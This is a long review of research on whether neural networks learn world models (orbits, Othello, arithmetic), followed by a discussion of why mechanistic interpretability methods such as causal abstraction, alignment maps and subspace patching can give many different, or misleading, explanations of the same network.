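Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But their appendix describes these samples, which they call galaxies, as random draws from one test set. If the model applied a few stable laws to different kinds of orbit, every sample would mix them in about the same way, and the regressions should return similar formulas. It seems more likely that no short formula fits the predictions and the regressions are fitting noise. That is still evidence that the model didn't learn Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence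 that it learned a collection of separate laws.

The researchers also gave a small version of the force task to three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Two examples would have been enough to check a suspected inverse-square law. In the sample prompt, the outcome times the squared distance is about 0.0212 at both of the points with known values. The test covered only five solar systems and dates from 2025, and all three companies have since released newer models.

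### Grouping inputs by their legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on the walker and Othello. They trained five kinds of network on random walks and on 20 million Othello games. Two of these, Mamba and Mamba-2, are newer designs that carry a running memory as recurrent networks do. The networks' top predictions were legal 100% of the time for the walker and at least 99.2% of the time for Othello, but their probe scores were much worse.

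| | Walker R-IB | Walker D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The walker's scores were high for two positions and fell as the researchers added more. On Othello, a transformer that started from random parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves didn't make the transformer rely more on the board when it learned a new task. By contrast, an Othello transformer trained on random games passed the sequence tests in the previous section almost perfectly. A model can apparently track the board well enough to continue a game without relying on it to learn a new task.

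The researchers suspected that the models group inputs by which moves are legal next. For the walker, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a model that did this would merge them. To test this, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. All five kinds of network were worse at distinguishing pairs with the same legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on the others. Since 0.63 is also far from 1, grouping by legal moves explains only part of the failure.

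A model fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board showed the same pattern. The board it predicted was often wrong in places but had the same legal moves as the true board.

They then fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board, such as which player has more discs. Pretraining on games clearly helped. The transformer answered the disc question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without pretraining. So the models had learned something useful about the board, despite their scores.

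The paper claims that networks with better probe scores also do better on these tasks, but its own tables don't support this. It combines the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reports correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. The ten networks in the tables (five pretrained, five not) give the same values with a negative sign, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. An untrained RNN with a ratio of 23 strongly influences this result, but the correlation is also between −0.6 and −0.7 among the five pretrained networks. R-IB alone does correlate with higher accuracy across the ten networks.

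### Kepler's ellipses are enough

One objection to the orbit experiment is that the planet's mass, which is part of the postulated state, hardly affects the training data. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass m₁, or G m₂/r², so m₁ cancels. A planet twice as heavy would follow the same path under twice the force, so a model could predict positions perfectly without representing the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second experiment on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably around their common centre of mass. The probe scores were still poor, and symbolic regression returned m₁/exp(r).

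Another objection is that the same state can be written in different ways. Once the star's mass is known, a planet's state can be given by four numbers, either its position and velocity or its ellipse's size, eccentricity and direction together with its place on the ellipse. Each set can be calculated from the other, so a network that stores the second set loses no information. But the probe's outputs were linear functions of a state that included position and velocity, and the conversion from the ellipse is not linear. A network that worked with ellipses would have to learn this conversion from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues argue that their probe is insensitive to equivalent representations because it depends only on whether two inputs share a state. This is true of the finite version of the probe but not of the version they used for orbits.

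Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that transformers can learn either description. (They are not the group behind the automata experiments.) They first examined the transformer that Vafa's group had released. Its vectors for the 7,000 bins formed only a rough map of space. The best linear prediction of the true coordinates from these vectors had an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds on this map, which makes distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues note that the network might store a better map in a nonlinear form.

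They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors built up until the generated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training trained the networks to correct such errors. The researchers varied how many earlier positions a network received as input, and used linear probes to look for the force and the parameters of the ellipse.

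| Quantity the probe reads | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Ellipse parameters | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

The reason is easy to see for two positions. If Δt is the time between positions, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

The input already contains the first two terms, so the network only has to compute the acceleration. With 100 positions, it is easier to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The longest orbit in the dataset takes about 18 time units and each trajectory covers about 20, so every planet completes at least one orbit. The networks with long contexts also predicted more accurately far ahead, so training on prediction alone would favour them.

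The two-position result depends on choices the researchers made because they already knew Newton's law. They limited the network to two positions, which is all the law needs, and gave every star the same mass. If the masses varied, as in the original experiment, two positions would not determine the next one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that computes forces would cope with radically unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 with a different type of network, as Vafa and colleagues note, but they too supplied part of the answer by building Newton's laws of motion into its design.

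### Whether fine-tuning damages what it tests

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits with physical settings outside the training range.

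| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most and made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from them, while the mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data. Every star in the fine-tuning set had a mass of 1, so the network could reduce its loss without using the quantities it had learned from more varied systems. This may explain the poor force vectors for our solar system, but not the results with 9,000 simulated systems, whose stars had many different masses.

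The frozen probe also does not show that the network has learned Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions gave 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on r and m₂, whereas the true law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. A probe could also find the acceleration in a network that never computes gravity, because acceleration is roughly the difference between two successive changes in position. If the network represents the last two positions and its predicted next position, a linear probe can estimate acceleration from those three positions.

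Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network learned in pretraining. In a simulation of supernova explosions, the pretrained networks predicted badly, and a frozen probe for internal energy had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18.3%, presumably because the network learned the task during fine-tuning. Comparison with an untrained network, as in the Othello experiment, helps to separate what was learned in pretraining from what was learned in fine-tuning.

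The two groups are partly measuring different things. The frozen probe tests whether the information is present, and the inductive bias probe tests whether the model relies on it when learning a new task. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model of orbits on other physics problems needs the model to rely on the information, so its presence alone is not enough.

### Plausible trajectories in the wrong proportions

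The orbit transformer did well on the task it was trained for, and the disputes concern what else it had learned. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in the generated trajectories. A diffusion model was trained on paths through a maze, selected so that their lengths were spread evenly over a fixed range. The model's paths solved the maze but were longer on average than the training paths. Each small detour had little effect on the training loss, which didn't measure path length.

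Suppose a quantity r can take two values, each with probability one half, and small errors sometimes make a trajectory look as if it came from the other value. If this happens to 10% of the trajectories from the first value and 2% of those from the second, the second value's apparent share rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.54. Errors equally common in both directions would cancel out.

To predict such shifts, the researchers imitated a diffusion model's typical errors. They replaced short pieces of each training trajectory with similar pieces from other trajectories and added some noise, because earlier work had found that diffusion models recombine local fragments of their training data. Then they measured r again. One of their tests used the tent map,

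x_{t+1} = r · min(x_t, 1 − x_t),

with r spread evenly between 0 and 2. The trained model produced too many trajectories with r between 1.1 and 1.4 and too few above 1.5, much as the method had predicted. The method also predicted the upward shift in path length for the maze and in energy for a simulated double pendulum. For a simple sine wave, it correctly predicted almost no shift. To set the strength of the imitated errors, the researchers used the trained model's overall error, so these predictions were not made entirely in advance.

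A model with no excess loss would produce values of r in the right proportions, because r can be calculated from the trajectory. The shift comes entirely from the remaining excess loss and is hard to detect from an average over trajectories. Showing the model more examples of the under-represented values didn't reliably help and sometimes made the shift worse. Telling the model which r to produce fixed the simple systems but only partly fixed the pendulum and the maze. Re-encoding the trajectories so that errors between neighbouring values would balance out worked best. Nishi and colleagues found similar shifts in transformers trained on the tent map, but they have no method yet for predicting them.

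### Arithmetic by many small rules

The rules of arithmetic are known, so it is a good place to look for piecemeal methods inside large language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined the circuit that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses for simple arithmetic. It found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the feed-forward layers compute the answer. Only a small share of the neurons in the middle and late layers mattered. The paper calls these neurons a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit it.

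For example, given 126 + 38, one rule might favour answers from 150 to 169, a second answers that end in 4, and a third multiples of 4. Only 164 satisfies all three, although none of the rules adds the two numbers or carries a digit.

Like the local rules in Othello-GPT, such a collection can be exact. For example, a sum that lies between 160 and 169 and ends in 4 must be 164. The school method differs in how it handles longer numbers, because carrying works at any length but rules about ranges have to cover each new range. The experiments used numbers up to 300 and single-token answers, so they don't test this difference.

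High accuracy can also have a simpler explanation. The smaller models in the study, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, did surprisingly well on whole-number division. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to the uneven distribution of the answers. If both numbers are random, the answer is 0 about half the time because the first number is smaller than the second.

The researchers found similar circuits in both of these models and in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Disabling heuristic neurons had a larger effect in the largest model than in the two smaller ones. The researchers suggest that its size and more modern training gave it a more developed set of heuristics. If so, the largest model improved on the piecemeal method instead of replacing it with a general procedure for addition.

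## Why several mechanistic explanations can fit one network

Nikankin and colleagues explained how Llama 3 adds by finding the few components that matter and working out what each one does. They studied the network's own mechanism, not the process that generated its data. Researchers can read and change any activation in a network and then run it again, but incompatible explanations of the same network can still pass the same tests.

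A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping from each of its steps to parts of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find one. Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour without the other components and then interpret it, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Or they can propose an algorithm first and then search the activations for variables that behave like those in the algorithm.

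### Two inputs, four neurons

A small example shows how both routes can leave a choice. Suppose a network receives two bits, A and B, and should output 1 if they differ. This function is called XOR, and it is the parity of two bits. The network has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, A + B)
h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)
h₃ = max(0, A − B)
h₄ = max(0, B − A)

It computes the score h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ and outputs 1 if the score is above 0.5.

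| Input AB | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete h₃ and h₄, the scores become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and every output is still right. The same happens if we delete h₁ and h₂ instead. Neurons h₁ and h₂ together compute "at least one, but not both", while h₃ and h₄ compute "A without B, or B without A". These are different algorithms for the same function. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons, six compute XOR on their own.

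Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose that, in the circuit using h₁ and h₂ alone, h₁ represents "at least one" (true when it is above 0) and h₂ represents "both". The output neuron could be computing "at least one and not both", or checking whether the two statements have different truth values. These rules disagree only when "both" is true and "at least one" is false, which no input can produce.

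An intervention can distinguish the two rules. If we run this two-neuron circuit on the input 11 but set h₁ to 0, its value on the input 00, the score is 0 − 2 = −2, so the output is 0, as the first rule predicts. The second rule predicts 1, so it is wrong about this circuit.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for networks small enough to allow it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, adding a little random noise to the inputs. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that were always right. For each one, they searched for every way of assigning logic gates to the neurons that agreed with the activations on the data. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

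On the second route, the researchers tested only two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly under interventions, and there were 159 ways to place them in it. Most of these explanations were incompatible by the paper's definition, meaning that they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Some of the differences are slight, though. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. If P means "not both" and Q means "neither", the first simplifies to "P and not Q", while the second amounts to "(P or Q) and (P and not Q)", which adds a redundant step. They differ in whether the output neuron uses one of its two inputs or both. As in the four-neuron example, the data don't include the case that would distinguish them.

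The researchers repeated the search on networks of different sizes, trained on various two-input logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matching algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one matching placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that used more than 70% of the network.

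Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, plausibly because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for redundant circuits. A two-input gate is an extreme case, with only four distinct inputs to explain, but Méloux and colleagues also found many valid circuits in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit. The researchers do not establish what happens in large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

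The hidden causes of exam marks were ambiguous because only the marks were visible. Researchers know every weight and activation in a network, so the remaining ambiguity is about what counts as a correct explanation.

### Swapping one variable at a time

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard for an explanation than reproducing the network's outputs. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes to the network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks.

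For example, the school method of addition computes 27 + 64 by adding 7 and 4, carrying a 1, and adding it to 2 + 6 to get the tens digit of 91. The carry in 18 + 11 is 0, so if we replace the carry in 27 + 64 with this 0, the algorithm returns 81.

An interchange intervention on a network replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry in its run on the first problem with those from its run on the second. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 81. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the altered network and the altered algorithm give the same answer.

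In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations h in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source)).

Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and others, finds a suitable φ by gradient descent, normally allowing only rotations. The main example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) is a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (the objects match in both pairs or differ in both). The expected algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. No groups of neurons in the network matched these intermediate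 results, but some coordinates did after a rotation.

In the four-neuron network, an interchange intervention can rule out an explanation that passes a circuit search. Suppose the explanation is that h₁ holds "at least one" and h₂ holds "both". If we run the full network on 01 with h₁ replaced by its value on 00, the algorithm predicts 0, but h₄ still contributes 1 to the score and the network outputs 1. The explanation is therefore correct for the two-neuron circuit but not for the whole network.

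Other explanations also pass the interchange test. If we treat all four neurons as one variable that represents the number of 1s in the input, an interchange always succeeds, because copying the whole layer also copies the output. The same is true if the variable represents whether the inputs differ. So perfect interchange accuracy doesn't determine how finely to divide the computation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under corresponding interventions also doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between a given pair of causal models isn't unique either.

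### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function on each layer, then any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
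2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinates, in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers the interventions that researchers normally use, which only swap in values that some input produces.

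The assumptions are mild. The paper shows that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random parameters, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice. The fifth requires only that the algorithm and the network agree when nobody intervenes.

The swapped carry shows why so little is needed. Taking one coordinate from 18 + 11 and the rest from 27 + 64 gives a combination that need not correspond to any real input. An unrestricted φ can map it back to any activation, including one that makes the network answer 81. If the set of inputs is countable, φ can do this for every combination, like an enormous lookup table, so the effect of the carry comes from φ rather than from the network. Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting.

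The theorem only shows that such maps exist, so the researchers tried to train them. They used invertible neural networks as alignment maps for a small three-layer network on the task of comparing two pairs. Under rotations, the match with the expected algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which would ordinarily suggest that the variables are harder to find there. With the invertible networks, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even a network with random parameters reached an accuracy above 80%, where guessing gives 50%. One algorithm stayed at about 50% under every map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists. The researchers think their trained maps were not flexible enough to find it.

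They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with models that had random parameters and couldn't do the task. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, linear maps approached a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

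Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction alone is not enough for mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can learn nothing about a network from it without also assuming something about how networks encode information. The dilemma, as they call it, is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables encoded in other ways, while those who allow any map can find whatever they look for. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

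### How a patched subspace can mislead

Limiting φ to rotations or linear maps does not remove every false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examined interventions that replace only one direction in a layer's activations.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 or +1 depending on some feature of the input, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every real input, but later layers would change the output if it rose to 1. Neither coordinate alone carries the feature to the output. Now suppose we patch along the diagonal direction between them, with a base activation of (−1, 0) and a source activation of (1, 0). The base's component along the diagonal is −0.71 and the source's is 0.71. Replacing the base's component with the source's adds (1, 1) to the base, which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output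 changes as if the diagonal direction encoded the feature.

Copying the whole activation from the source instead gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. So in this example, a partial patch that works better than the full patch is a warning sign.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. Suppose an earlier layer writes the feature along the diagonal, as (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and later layers read only the second coordinate. Patching along the diagonal changes the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, but the diagonal does carry the feature. An explanation can therefore be correct even if it involves an ignored direction. Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues saw in practice came from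 how they trained and evaluated their interventions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a wider class of false positives, in which the second direction can be active on ordinary inputs. These false positives require only one direction that separates inputs by some feature and another that controls some output. The researchers prove that if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, relative to the spread within each group, an invertible linear map can join the directions so that the feature appears to control the output, even if the two directions are unrelated in the network's computation. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

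The researchers demonstrated this with a rule that neither English speakers nor the one-billion-parameter Pythia model follow, which assigns singular verbs to masculine subjects ("The man next to the counter is") and plural verbs to feminine ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). They trained a map consisting of a rotation and a linear transformation of two coordinates. When they used it to swap the subject's gender, the model's predictions shifted strongly between singular and plural verbs.

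Their second case, the carry in two-digit addition, is less contrived. Other researchers had proposed this variable for Llama 3.1 8B but failed to find it with rotations. The slightly more flexible map found it in two dimensions of a layer. Removing those dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The drop is larger than most of those random fluctuations, and the researchers acknowledge that language models can partly compensate for a missing component.

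The researchers also mapped the model's output at every point of the two-dimensional plane. For the genuine rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, ordinary prompts already lay where the model produces the correct verb. For the false rules, prompts with different values of the feature were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed only along the other. This check is useful, though it works only when two dimensions are enough to represent the alleged variable.

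### Equal performance, different internals

Ambiguity about how to explain one network is a separate problem from real differences between networks. Li, Guo and Andreas found two algorithms among transformers trained to track permutations. Such differences also occur in modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

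Both of the main algorithms they describe place the numbers around a circle. With 12 positions, as on a clock, each step is 30 degrees. The clock algorithm adds the two angles. For 11 + 3, it adds 330 and 90 degrees to get 420, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies at 30 degrees, and the midpoint between 5 and 9, which also add to 2 on a clock, lies opposite it at 210 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees after wrapping around. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. If the two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and gives no direction. A network can get round this by using several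 circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle won't be opposite on all of them.

The two algorithms lead to different levels of confidence in the network's answers. The clock's score for a candidate answer depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The pizza's score is also multiplied by the distance from the midpoint to the centre, so it shrinks when the numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, among others, to classify networks. Those with fixed, equal attention weights learned versions of the pizza algorithm, which fits the fact that equal weights can only average the inputs. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock. Small changes in the settings could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

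*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) later challenged the conclusion that these are fundamentally different solutions. It argues that transformers and simpler networks all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from partial information about its position on several circles. Both descriptions can be right at different levels of detail, and explaining why confidence drops for opposite numbers requires the more detailed one.

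Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied bracket languages in *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*. The task is to predict the next bracket in a correctly nested sequence with limited depth. A programmer would use a stack, which keeps a list of the open brackets. The researchers proved that a transformer doesn't need the analogous attention pattern, which focuses on the most recent unclosed bracket.

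Their argument uses the fact that inserting a matched pair such as "( )" into a sequence doesn't change what may come next. If each pair changed the sum that attention computes, many inserted pairs would eventually overwhelm everything else, so each pair's contributions must cancel. Many different attention weights can satisfy this condition, because the vectors that attention adds up can compensate for them. In one layer, the attention pattern can be nearly random while the network remains correct. Transformers trained in the usual way also arrived at very different attention patterns. So the lack of a stack-like attention pattern isn't evidence that a network fails to track the brackets.

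Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks with an even simpler task in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same images.

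The evolved and trained networks produced nearly identical pictures, but changing individual weights had different effects. In the evolved network for a skull, some weights controlled a meaningful part of the image, such as how far the mouth opened. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort many parts at once. No test on the picture's pixels could reveal this difference, but it would matter to anyone modifying the picture or training the network further. The inductive bias probe similarly revealed differences that ordinary prediction did not. The comparison covers only a few images and very small networks, so it is weak evidence about how large models organise what they learn.

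### Prediction and control without uniqueness

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be good. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, under which an explanation succeeds if it lets people predict and control the network. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Wu and colleagues rely partly on this view to defend distributed alignment search, since the explanations it finds can still be used to predict and manipulate a model.

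Geiger and colleagues develop the reply further by comparing the theorem on flexible maps to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived map gives control over a network, and they are willing to call the result an implementation of the algorithm, but they deny that every such implementation explains much. People who study a network usually want to know what it will do on inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or on a task with no precise boundary.

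By this standard, many of the flexible maps fail. When Sutter and Minder's group trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on other names, its accuracy was low because the lookup table had no entries for them. A map that reflects how the network handles names should work on new names too. As a positive example, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others on a task that asks whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables located with linear maps helped predict whether the model would still succeed when the question was changed, for instance by giving the price in Turkish lira.

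Predictions can also distinguish between rival algorithms proposed for the same network. For parity, testing a transformer on inputs with numbers of 1s it did not see in training should show whether it counts the 1s or combines the parities of neighbouring stretches in pairs. But if two explanations agree on every input and intervention that anyone cares about, the pragmatic view gives no reason to choose between them, and its defenders can accept that.

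### Narrowing the field

Someone who wants a single explanation can add criteria such as simplicity, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't pick one out in their experiments. They also question whether an entirely different algorithm should be rejected for having one extra component. They suggest instead that an explanation should account for every part of the network, as causal abstraction in its full form requires. In the four-neuron network, this would rule out the explanation based only on h₁ and h₂, because it ignores the other two neurons, which also produce the answer.

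They also recommend a framework by Vilas and others, modelled on cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers explain a network at several levels and check whether the explanation holds up under different kinds of tests. No theorem guarantees that exactly one explanation will pass them all. Still, the failures described above are fairly specific, and a false explanation that passes one test often fails another. For example, the false carry variable passed the interchange test but was almost unnecessary for addition.

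A third reply is to restrict the alignment maps. If only rotations or linear maps are allowed, not every algorithm fits every network, so a good match is informative again. Geiger and colleagues justify this restriction on the grounds that later layers can easily read out linearly encoded information, so a linear map is more likely to find variables that the network uses. Sutter and Minder's group saw the linear maps improve as their language model learned the task. They were inclined to take this as support for linear encoding, but could not justify the inference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on its own task.

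Restricting the maps to linear ones may be wrong for some networks. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that memorise sequences by storing a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude, so no linear map can separate the two. They knew of no variable encoded non-linearly, in this causal sense, in a pretrained large language model. The restriction is also too loose, because parasite features arise even with linear maps. It makes it harder for an explanation to pass the test by accident, but researchers still need to test the explanation on new inputs and check that the network depends on the variable.

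Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute a variable itself, so a high score may reflect the probe rather than the network. Researchers proposed remedies such as comparing the probe's score with its score on random labels and penalising complicated probes. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled.

### Present, used, computed

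Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three claims about a variable: that the network contains information about it, that the network uses that information, and that the network runs an algorithm in which the variable is one of the steps. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What can produce a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A simple probe reads the variable on new inputs, and does much better than on an untrained network | A probe powerful enough to compute the variable itself |
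| The network uses it | Changing the variable changes the output as expected, the altered activations resemble ones that real inputs produce, and removing the variable harms performance | A dormant direction, or two unrelated directions that a map has joined |
| The network runs a given algorithm | Interchanges of all the algorithm's variables succeed under a restricted map, the results hold on new inputs, and the rival algorithms fail | A map flexible enough to act as a lookup table |

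The accurate board probes in the chess models support only the first claim. The evidence for belief states in transformers is stronger, because editing them in language models moved the predictions in the expected direction. This is evidence that the models use the belief states, but it doesn't explain how they update them. The patching experiments on permutation tracking provide evidence about the third claim.

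A network with redundant parts may not need a variable that it normally uses, so the removal test can mislead. In the four-neuron network, deleting h₁ and h₂ changes no output, although both neurons contribute to the score on some inputs. Unchanged performance after a variable is removed therefore suggests but does not prove that the network does not use it.

Geiger and colleagues add a condition for calling a variable a representation: it must not only carry information that the system uses, but also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a network that compares pairs of objects treats one mismatched pair as a match and then gives the wrong final answer. An algorithm with the variable "these two are the same" explains the mistake as a wrong value of that variable. In a more complicated algorithm that reproduces the network exactly, including this error, no variable has a wrong value. Choosing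 the first algorithm means preferring a less accurate description of the network because it is simpler or predicts better elsewhere.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the scope and standards of interpretability research as still evolving, with recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. It proposes an evaluation framework with five dimensions and warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. It also lists failure modes of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. One is that the features change with the random seed, which is another form of the uniqueness problem. Many researchers hope that internal explanations will reveal dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses, but Barez and colleagues consider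 it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for that.

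## Which training data and which demands single out the mechanism

Restricting the alignment maps reduces the number of explanations that fit a trained network. The data and the task can also restrict which mechanism the network learns. The Othello and taxi models recovered more of the rules when trained on random games and routes than on skilled ones. For several settings, theorists have worked out how much variation is enough to single out the mechanism.

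### A bit that never changes

Suppose an input consists of bits that are each 1 or −1, and the true rule multiplies the first two, giving x₁x₂. If x₁ is 1 in every training example, x₁x₂ equals x₂ in all of them, so a network that outputs x₂ has the lowest possible loss. But it is wrong on every input where x₁ is −1. Infinitely many other rules also fit, because x₂ plus (1 − x₁) times any function of the input still equals x₂ when x₁ is 1.

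*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies which of these rules a network learns when the training data omit part of the input domain. The degree of a rule is the largest number of bits it multiplies, so x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. For several kinds of network, including some transformers, the paper gives theoretical and experimental evidence that training finds the lowest-degree rule that fits the data. Other networks, such as those trained with larger learning rates, learn mostly this rule, with a small amount of higher-degree terms.

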